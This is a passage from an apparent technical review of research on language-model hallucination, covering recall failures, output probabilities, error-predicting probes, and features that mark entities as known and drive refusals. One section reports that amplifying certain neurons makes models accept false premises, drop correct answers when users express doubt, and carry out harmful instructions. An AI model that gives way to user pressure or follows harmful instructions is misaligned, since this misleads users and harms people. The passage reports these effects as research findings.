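Simhi and colleagues also added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors about known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of those about unknown facts. The improvement probably didn't come from the wording, because a very similar instruction had accompanied some of the original errors. A model that usually recalls a fact may do so again after almost any change to the prompt. The contrast with unknown facts still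 supports the distinction between lacking a fact and failing to recall it.

Six wrong answers don't prove that the model lacks a fact, however. It might answer correctly on a seventh attempt or, as in WikiProfile, after reading a suitable passage. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, checked the classification by steering the models' internal activity towards correct answers. This reduced errors about known facts by up to 22%, and errors about supposedly unknown facts by less than 8%. They reason that steering can't supply missing facts, so any real improvement in the second group suggests that the test had misclassified some of those facts as unknown.

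A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it knows the fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the main results, certainty was above the threshold for between 10% and 40% of errors about known facts. For an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, about a fifth of these errors began with a token with a probability of at least 0.9.

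The confident errors also tended to recur. With Llama on TriviaQA, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 27% (the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with about 4% for equally large random sets of errors. Some recall failures must therefore have a systematic cause.

### Facts the model knows separately

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether a strong association can override facts that a model states correctly when asked about them alone. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives the two names, a description that broadly fits both people, and a decisive fact that rules one of them out. In an illustrative example, the model is told that the physicist did not formulate special relativity and must choose between Enrico Fermi and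 Albert Einstein. The correct answer is Fermi, but the model may choose Einstein because it strongly associates him with relativity.

Two further questions, asked separately, test whether the model knows the decisive fact about each scientist. With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs, but it chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors. Across the eight combinations of model and thinking level, the share of errors made despite two correct answers ranged from 36% to 80%.

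Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest share, even though it chose the wrong scientist in only about 3% of cases. It answered both separate questions correctly for at least 97% of the pairs, so missing knowledge had few chances to cause errors. Missing knowledge still mattered in every model. GPT-5.2 with extensive thinking, for example, was wrong 37% of the time when it had missed at least one separate question and 6% when it had answered both correctly.

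When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight combinations made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the scientists when given the facts. Without the profiles, they had difficulty retrieving and applying those facts during the comparison.

Hu and colleagues explain this as competition between two associations, a correct one and a shortcut. Their theorem states approximately that

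P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (π_s / π_c) × (r_s / r_c)

Here π_s and π_c are the frequencies of the shortcut and the correct association in the training data, and r_s and r_c are the probabilities that each association leads to its own answer. If the shortcut was much more common in training, the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the correct one.

The theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two associations, which excludes most of the influence that the decisive fact should have. Hu and colleagues say that stronger evidence in the prompt can overcome the shortcut, and that their experiments did not measure training frequencies or observe the competition inside the models. Fame alone doesn't explain the errors, because every model did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The associations may be more specific,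 such as a link between a person and a particular award, but a model might also fail because it has to retrieve two facts at once.

### When recall fails, and why

A hint can show where in an answer recall goes wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (a different paper from the one above with the same main title), Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token made accuracy worse, so the improvement depended on which token the models were given.

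But the token also reveals part of the answer. If Michael Batkin really played pickleball, the letters "pick" would let a model name the sport without knowing anything about him. The improvement was smaller when the token revealed less, as in Russian, where the token is often a single letter.

Sok and colleagues looked for signs that the models had encoded the answers. The models could solve most of the questions that the hint had corrected by reasoning without it. They also continued more confidently from a correct first token than from an equally probable wrong one that began the same type of answer. These results suggest that many recall failures occur at the commitment step, when the model begins the wrong answer although it could have completed the right one. Trying different first letters without access to the correct answer helped little, because the models favoured their own wrong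 beginnings.

Behavioural tests can show when a model goes wrong without showing why. Suppose a model can complete the Oasis passage but names the Stone Roses, another Manchester band, when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The early layers may have failed to retrieve Oasis from the club's name, so the model guessed a plausible band. Or they may have retrieved Oasis, but the Stone Roses scored higher at the final position. A hint or some thinking might correct the answer in either case, so a correction wouldn't show which had happened.

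WikiProfile also provides little evidence on whether a familiar name suppresses a refusal, because its scores leave refusals out. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) measured restraint using questions about invented entities, recent events and other matters that models should be unable to answer reliably. Fourteen models scored between 0.31 and 0.81 on a combined measure of restraint and calibration. But the test doesn't separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it fails to recall, and it doesn't examine whether recognising a name triggers the answer.

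## Output probabilities and internal states at a wrong answer

If a model names the Stone Roses when the right answer is Oasis, the reply doesn't show how close the model came to answering Oasis. Researchers can measure this in open models by reading the probability of every possible next token and the internal activity that produced it. Because these measurements don't change the model, they can show what accompanies an error but not, on their own, what causes it.

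### Probability on the right answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability models give to the right answer at the commitment step. They asked 18 Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short questions each, from TriviaQA and a similar set, Natural Questions, and had the models choose the most likely token at every step. The nine instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests, usually start their reply with the answer, so their commitment step is the first token.

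Many answers have several accepted names that begin with different tokens. Yeom and colleagues add their probabilities together:

P_mass = Σ p(v | question), summed over every first token v that could begin an accepted form of the right answer

The datasets list the accepted names, typically 5 to 20 per question. After adding variants in capitalisation and spacing, the researchers usually summed over 12 to 20 first tokens. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass is at least 0.2.

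In the main example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin this answer have a total probability of 0.501, with 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C", 0.115 for "St" and the rest for rarer forms. The token "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", has a probability of only 0.312, but the model outputs it because it is the most likely single token.

Commitment failures make up between 16% and 47% of the wrong answers from the instruction-tuned models, and the share rises with model size. The table gives the results for six of the nine models. Its last column counts only the commitment failures in which the model's first token fits no form of the right answer.

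| Model | Wrong answers (of 3,000) | Commitment failures | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The share of errors that are commitment failures rises partly because other errors become rarer. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, commitment failures increase from 401 to 780, while all other errors fall from 2,158 to 879.

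The trend also spans different model generations. The largest Qwen model belongs to an older series than the smaller ones, and the Llama models come from two releases. Still, the share doubles within Qwen3.5 alone. Yeom and colleagues also say they compressed the weights of the smaller Qwen models to four bits each, but elsewhere in the paper they give 16-bit precision for the same models. Compression can shift a model's probabilities, so it could distort a comparison between sizes.

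### What counts as support

In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token fits the right answer but the continuation does not. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", P_mass counts all the probability on "Adam" as support for Smith, even if the model was going to write "Levine" from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that P_mass can't distinguish support for Smith from support for Levine, and that many names share an opening such as "Sir" or "Saint".

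In the two largest instruction-tuned models, roughly 80% of these diverging answers match an accepted name for two tokens, not just one. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington". Some of the others may not be errors at all. A program marked the answers by matching text against the accepted names, so it could reject "Saint Basil's" if the list contained only "Saint Basil's Cathedral". A correct but shortened name would then look exactly like a divergence. (The Carver answer contains the accepted name in full, so the usual form of this test would have marked it correct.)

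The stricter count avoids the problem of shared first tokens but covers only 3% to 10% of wrong answers. Even among these, split probability rarely accounts for the error in large models. The rival token typically has more probability than all forms of the right answer combined, 1.45 times as much in Llama 3.1 70B and 1.65 times as much in Qwen2.5 72B. When Yeom and colleagues grouped tokens by answer and chose the group with the highest total, they corrected only 2.4% of these failures in the Llama model (about four answers) and 1.8% in the Qwen model (about two). The Saint Basil's example is more typical of small models and base models, but even in the two largest base models the same method corrected only about 6% of these failures.

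The paper's main text gives split probability a larger role. It compares failures by Qwen3.5 9B under the stricter count with correct answers for which P_mass is also at least 0.2. The most likely form of the right answer has an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. The paper presents this as a difference in how the probability is distributed, but the total probability across all forms differs by nearly the same amount (about 0.26 and 0.79). The right answer therefore had less probability overall in the failures, as the paper acknowledges in an appendix. Part of the difference also follows from the definition of a failure, because no form of the right answer can have a probability above 0.5 if a rival token is more likely than all of them.

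A total of 0.2 also does not show that the model has encoded the fact. A model that has narrowed the answer down to three equally plausible cities gives each a probability of about 0.33, which passes the threshold even though the model is only guessing. Raising the threshold to 0.4 reduces commitment failures from 47% to 37% of wrong answers in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 16% to 7% in the 1B model. The share still increases with model size, but its level depends heavily on the threshold.

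Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning. The rates don't support this, because commitment failures are also common in large base models, at 42% of wrong answers for Qwen2.5 72B and 40% for Llama 3.1 70B. Both base models have higher rates than their instruction-tuned versions at a threshold of 0.1 and lower rates at 0.4. Most of the smaller Qwen base models have very low rates, but they tend to begin with a blank line, so their first token gives little information about the answer.

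The contrast is clearer in the probability of the wrong first token under the stricter count. This probability rises with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models, but stays near 0.3 in base models. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make large models give the wrong token a higher probability when they fail, without making these failures much more common.

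A strong rival token would be expected if a related but wrong concept outweighs the right one inside the model, but the same probabilities could also come from a guess between two candidates. It is unclear whether the pattern extends to longer replies. Yeom and colleagues also collected 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5 9B. In the main text, they report that the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the commitment step even when the model got it wrong, but in the appendix they describe the same measurement as near zero.

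### Probes that predict errors

Output probabilities show only the end of the computation. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier signs of error in the internal activity of four Mistral and Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters. They let each model answer freely, then marked the answers right or wrong, excluding refusals. They trained linear probes to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal vector at a single token.

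They report results as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

How well a probe detects wrong answers depends a good deal on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, a probe at the last token of the reply reached an AUC of 0.71, while a probe at the answer itself reached 0.85. The best score based on output probabilities was 0.75. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the gap between the probe and output probabilities was narrower, at 0.83 and 0.79.

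A probe of the Mistral model's activity at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, gave an AUC of 0.76. There is no answer to check at that point, so the probe may instead detect that the question is difficult or the subject obscure.

Probes transferred poorly to new data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including arithmetic, film reviews and questions about pronouns, and tested them on the other nine. Most scores were above chance, but they rarely beat the output probabilities, which require no training. The probes did transfer between tasks that call for similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals related to truth, each tied to a skill, rather than a universal one.

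They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the errors by pattern. Probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers well (AUC 0.84 to 0.90). They were much worse at identifying questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67), or for which a right and a wrong answer were about equally common (0.61 to 0.68). A competing concept would most naturally produce these last two patterns. Probes of this kind seem to detect scattered guessing better than they detect a stable competing concept.

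In another test, a probe chose among the 30 answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. A majority vote always fails on such questions, which left much room for improvement. Still, the result shows that a probe can use the model's activity to identify the right answer even when the model rarely gives it.

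### Right answers that the model does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, developed this comparison into a measure of hidden knowledge. They define knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher for a score based on its internal activity than for any score based on its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output-based scores: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, they used a linear probe on the model's activity after the question and a proposed answer.

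One study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. A language model then marked each answer as right or wrong.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. There were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The output probability ranked three of these pairs correctly, the "True" score five, and the probe all eight.

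The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. The probe's K was 40% higher on average, comparable to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because the model was fairly good at judging answers when prompted directly.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. A preference for likely answers does not easily explain this. The probe could have learned such a preference, because in its training pairs the right answer was the model's top answer and the wrong one was a less likely sample. But that preference would have lowered the ranking of a correct answer with almost no probability.

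But the probe, like a multiple-choice question, tests recognition, not recall. In the B58 example, the question and the right answers even share the word "Volvo". The probe also gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so it rated that answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right, though more likely to be right than the others.

The practical gain was also small. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers supplied the correct answers that the models had failed to produce.

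### Invented entities in long text

With short questions, it is easy to tell which words to examine, but a long answer may contain dozens of names and dates, some right and some wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag the invented ones as the model writes them. They collected long answers about medical, legal, biographical and other topics, and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to check each person, place, date or citation. They labeled every token in an unsupported entity as part of a hallucination.

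For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy samples several continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread across the groups. Both figures pool all the entities in an answer, although uncertainty may be a weaker sign of error once the text already contains one. Obeso and colleagues raised the probe's AUC to 0.90 by also training a small set of additional weights inside the model, but this changes the activity that the probe measures.

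The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test with errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The procedure also counted an entity as hallucinated if the search found too little information to decide. Some true but obscure details must therefore have been labelled as hallucinated, and a probe could improve its score by learning to detect obscurity.

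Obeso and colleagues report better transfer than Orgad and colleagues. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short questions, but training on short questions was not enough for probes to work on long answers. Probes trained only on entities could also detect wrong answers to mathematical problems. A probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text written by another.

### Why a predictive signal may play no part in the error

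This last result shows that a probe can predict an error from internal activity that didn't cause it, since the probed model only read the false citation and another model wrote it. The probe must be using something that the reader can pick up from the text, such as an implausible reference or a level of detail at which models often go wrong. The same kind of signal may be present in the model that wrote the citation without having influenced what it wrote.

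Obscurity could produce such a signal in ordinary question answering. Suppose that the training data rarely mention a certain footballer. The model will often be wrong about him, and its activity at his name may also reflect how rare the name is. A probe can use the rarity to predict errors even if no later layer does. In the simplest case, the score of an answer depends on the residual stream *x* through one direction *u*, and the probe reads another direction *v* at right angles to it. Adding to the activity along *v* changes the probe's prediction but not the score:

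u · (x + αv) = u · x + α(u · v) = u · x

A real network has further nonlinear layers, so comparing directions can't settle the question, and steering or ablation is needed. The same is true of the features that Ferrando and colleagues linked to uncertainty about the upcoming answer.

A study's design can still rule out some of these alternatives. Orgad and colleagues' main detection tests compare answers to different questions, so the obscurity of some subjects could explain their results. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, which keeps the subject constant. Their probe might still respond to how familiar each answer is, or how well it fits the type of question, but a better ranking of answers to the same question is stronger evidence that the model has information about the fact.

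### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual MLP neurons that are more active when a model gives a false answer, then changed the activity of those neurons.

To find them, they sampled ten answers to each of a large number of TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without declining. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output:

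contribution of neuron j = size of the vector that j adds / size of the layer's total output

They averaged this separately over the answer tokens and over the rest of the reply. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false replies from everything else, using a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, called "H-Neurons", made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

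Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. On TriviaQA, the six classifiers scored 70% to 84%, while classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons scored 56% to 68%. On biomedical questions, the six scored 66% to 76%. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", five of them scored 72% to 97%, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, worse than guessing.

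Since the right and wrong answers in the training set came from different questions, the neurons might respond to unfamiliar subjects and not to errors as such. The interventions show that they do more than correlate with errors, though not exactly what. Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, as in a question about a cat's feathers
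- following false information in the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it
- carrying out harmful instructions

Compliance generally rose as the neurons became more active, and it rose faster in the smaller models. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 3 4B, where stronger activity at first made the model give way to doubting users more often, then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that large changes push the network into states it doesn't normally enter.

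They conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of the truth, and that hallucination is one result. However, they do not report whether altering the neurons changed the rate of false answers to ordinary factual questions. They measured TriviaQA performance with the neurons suppressed, but only to help choose the strength of the penalty. They also do not describe altering random neurons by the same factors, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network in general.

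The link to compliance may not explain why a model answers when it should decline, as Claude did when asked about Karpathy's papers. The classifier learned to separate true answers from false ones, but its training set contained no consistent refusals, so it never had to separate answering from declining.

Gao and colleagues present two pieces of evidence that these neurons arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. First, classifiers trained on the instruction-tuned models also detected errors in the corresponding base models, with an AUC well above chance for all six models on three question sets and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Second, later training changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. On a scale where 1 marks the least-changed neuron and 0.5 is the average, they averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small. The tendency was weaker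 in some of the Gemma and Llama models, where the averages are known only to exceed 0.58.

Post-training therefore does not seem to create the signal. This is compatible with Yeom and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning makes wrong choices more decisive, since later layers could respond more strongly to activity that was already there. But Gao and colleagues altered the neurons only in instruction-tuned models, so their results do not show whether the same neurons lead a base model to give false answers.

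## Experiments on features that mark an entity as known

To find out whether a model uses information about how obscure a subject is, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and observe its reply. Ferrando and colleagues (ICLR 2025) did this with features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. In the same year, Lindsey and colleagues traced similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that they suppress the model's default refusal. These two studies are the main evidence that a familiar name can lead a model to answer a question it should decline. Later tests found that such features have much less effect at the strengths they normally reach.

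### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They wrote incomplete sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete them. They classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two right answers about it and unknown if it gave none, and they dropped entities with exactly one.

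This rule is easier to meet for some of the four types than for others. A film has six attributes on the list, including its genre and cast, while a player has only three (birthplace, birth date and teams), so a model has more chances to get two right for a film. A city's country is also much easier to guess than a player's date of birth.

The researchers then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name. They gave every feature a separation score:

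s = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

For example, a feature that fires on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown players scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 for players. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find features that mark unknown entities.

A high score for players might only mean that the feature responds to famous athletes. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked each feature by its worst score across the four entity types. A feature that scores 0.95 for players but 0.1 for songs would rank below one that scores at least 0.4 for every type. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, since these are unlikely to be specific to names. This left one "known" and one "unknown" feature per model for the main experiments.

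The "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separate known from unknown entities are in the middle layers. Separation scores rise until about layer 9 of 26 and then level off.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature fired on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The "known" feature fired on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. So the features distinguish new songs from old ones imperfectly, and in Gemma the "unknown" feature misses nearly half of the new ones. The "known" feature's false positives look like the errors that Guo and Li's theorem predicts for a membership test with limited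 memory. But they could have simpler causes, because song titles often reuse familiar phrases and some of these songs may have been in the training data after all.

Another possibility is that the features respond to how predictable a name is. A model trained on text about the Beatles gives "Submarine" a higher probability after "Yellow" than after "Turquoise". To test this possibility, the researchers ran the models on ordinary web text and compared the features' activity with the probability of each token. The correlation never exceeded 0.07. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the features are inactive on at least 97% of tokens, and a feature that is almost always zero will correlate weakly with nearly anything. Comparing known and unknown names with equally predictable endings would be a better test.

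### Steering Gemma towards refusal

The sparse autoencoders were trained on base models, which are not taught to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same features affect the chat versions. They asked the chat models 100 questions about unknown entities, adding a feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

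Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question when the "unknown" feature was added, whatever the type of entity. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding ten random features in the same way served as a baseline.

Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would normally decline to discuss. Both effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B the "known" feature didn't reduce refusals at all. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that unfamiliarity can cause refusals than that familiarity can cause hallucinations, though only the latter would explain an error like the Karpathy answer.

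The additions were also very large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Ferrando and colleagues show how Gemma 2 2B's reply changes with strength when it is asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born. With no addition, it answers "Berlin". At a strength of 100 it still says he was born in Germany, and at 200 it declines to answer. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it describes him as a professional soccer player. At 1,200 the reply starts with a fragment of a word.

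A further experiment avoids this problem by removing the feature instead of adding it. The researchers edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that nothing could be written along the "unknown" direction *d*. Each output *o* became

o − (d · o) d

Refusals fell sharply in Gemma 2 2B and also fell in Llama. This shows that the direction affects refusals even when it isn't pushed to unusual strengths. However, the edit applies at every layer and every token, so it may also remove other information that lies along the same direction.

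### Attention to the name

Recall depends on later attention heads that extract an attribute from the last token of the name. Ferrando and colleagues examined two such heads in Gemma 2 2B. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

Adding the "unknown" feature at the name reduced this attention, even when the model knew the entity, and adding the "known" feature increased it. The researchers compared each feature with ten random ones, averaging over all later heads. The "known" feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The "unknown" feature lowered it significantly in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma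 2 9B, although that model's second-best "unknown" feature did so in nine. These tests used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, compared with the 400 to 550 used to produce refusals.

This is one way failed recognition could cause a wrong answer. The early layers might retrieve the right attribute, but if the model doesn't recognise the name, later heads may attend to the name too little to pass the attribute on. Ferrando and colleagues measured the change in attention but not whether the model then answered incorrectly. A head that attends less to a name may still transfer enough information for the model to answer correctly.

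The researchers also asked the models directly, with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know. Steering with the recognition features shifted the answer slightly in the expected direction.

### A feature that predicts errors

A model can recognise an entity and still be wrong about the attribute it is asked about. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a separate signal of uncertainty in chat models. They excluded refusals and compared each feature's activity between right and wrong answers, measured just before the model began its reply. They again ranked features by their worst result across entity types.

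The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text it fires on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This analysis excluded players because the model refused almost every question about them.

The researchers didn't steer this feature, so it may reflect how difficult a question is without influencing whether the model declines.

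### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about Michael Batkin's sport and used attribution graphs to trace what caused the first token of its apology.

At this token, features related to sport raise the scores of the names of sports, while "can't answer" features promote an apology and have the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features are strengthened by features that are active in almost any chat prompt, so refusal appears to be the default before the model takes the content of the question into account. They are also strengthened by "unknown name" features, which respond to the separate parts of Batkin's name and to first names in general.

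When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which become weaker or inactive, and the model answers "Basketball".

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity of the features in the real model:

| Question | Normal reply | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
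| Michael Batkin's sport | Refusal | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" features | A seemingly random sport, including chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate "unknown name" features | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Refusal | Activate "known answer" features | A hallucinated answer |
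| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually a refusal |

The Batson and Karpathy questions differ only in the name. For Batson, none of the "known answer" features are active, and two "unknown name" features support the refusal. For Karpathy, several of the features found on the Jordan question are active, though more weakly. They inhibit the refusal, and the model names a famous paper from the right field. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model may have recognised Karpathy's name without knowing a paper he wrote.

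The word order does not force this mistake, because "paper" comes before the name in "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy". Features at the name could in principle reflect whether the model knows one of his papers, but the result suggests that they respond largely to the person.

The failure of the "unknown name" features to cause a refusal for Jordan was unexpected. A simple sum shows why it need not contradict the rest of the account:

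refusal signal = default + unknown name − known answer

Suppose the model refuses when the signal is positive. The signal might be 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 for Batkin and 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 for Jordan. Activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan would raise it to 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, which is still too low for a refusal. But activating them strongly enough should eventually cause one. If it doesn't, the "unknown name" features may matter less than the graph implies, or the features for Jordan may cancel their effect in later layers.

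Other experiments in the same paper inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, a larger change than switching them off. Because the interventions on refusals also needed unusually high strengths, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say their case studies prove that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but don't show how common it is, and the Karpathy account is based on a single question.

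### The features at their normal strength

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the two features that Ferrando and colleagues chose in Gemma 2 2B affect refusals at strengths that occur naturally. They reproduced the strong steering effect, but the "unknown" feature increased refusals only when they pushed it beyond the range it reaches on ordinary inputs. Changing it within that range made almost no difference.

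They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from one question to the other. They express the result as a fraction of the natural difference in refusals:

ρ = (R_installed − R_known) / (R_unknown − R_known)

R_known and R_unknown are the normal refusal rates for questions about known and unknown entities, and R_installed is the rate for known entities after the feature is set to its value from the question about an unknown entity. Suppose a model refuses 10% of questions about known entities and 60% about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value raises the refusal rate for known entities to 15%, then ρ = (15 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.1. If ρ were 1, it would mean that the feature can produce the whole difference in refusal rates by itself.

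This fraction was small for both published features. We know the test can detect larger effects because a separately fitted direction for refusing instructions changed behaviour at natural strengths, and so did a set of 147 features for grammatical agreement in a small Pythia model.

The result doesn't rule out a role for recognition in general. Che and Li also tested a broader measure, the difference between a model's average activity on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the "unknown" value along this direction strongly affected refusals, but removing it from questions about unknown entities had only a weak effect. The direction can therefore trigger refusals, but other signals seem able to sustain them without it. In Gemma, removal had a stronger effect than installation. Recognition may be spread over several features, including the published pair.

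This would also help explain why copying a value had a small effect, while refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown" direction from the weights. Che and Li changed the feature at the name, while the edited weights affected every token, including those just before the reply.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) repeated the search for recognition features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. The best single feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.81. Two simpler methods, a linear probe and a difference of averages, scored 0.89 and 0.86, though the difference between the feature and the probe was not statistically reliable. As in Gemma, the signal peaked in the middle layers.

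Steering this feature did not improve the calibration of refusals, meaning how well the model's refusals match what it doesn't know. This is compatible with the near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues produced. A model that refuses every question declines more of the questions it can't answer, but it also declines more of those it can, so its refusals are no better calibrated.

Vicentino then ablated 200 features at once, about 0.3% of those in the autoencoder. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of the same size. Claude's grading of the replies showed that the model was making more things up. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to 0%. Without the grading, the size of the effect could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a calibration mechanism.

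In these figures, replies about known entities that were neither right nor wrong, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. Someone who counted only refusals might have called this an improvement. The unmodified model was right only 8% of the time about entities that counted as known, so the label is weak evidence that it knew the facts in the questions. The ablation could also have removed information about the entities themselves, in which case the correct answers would have disappeared even if recognition plays no part in recall.

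### Newer models and other languages

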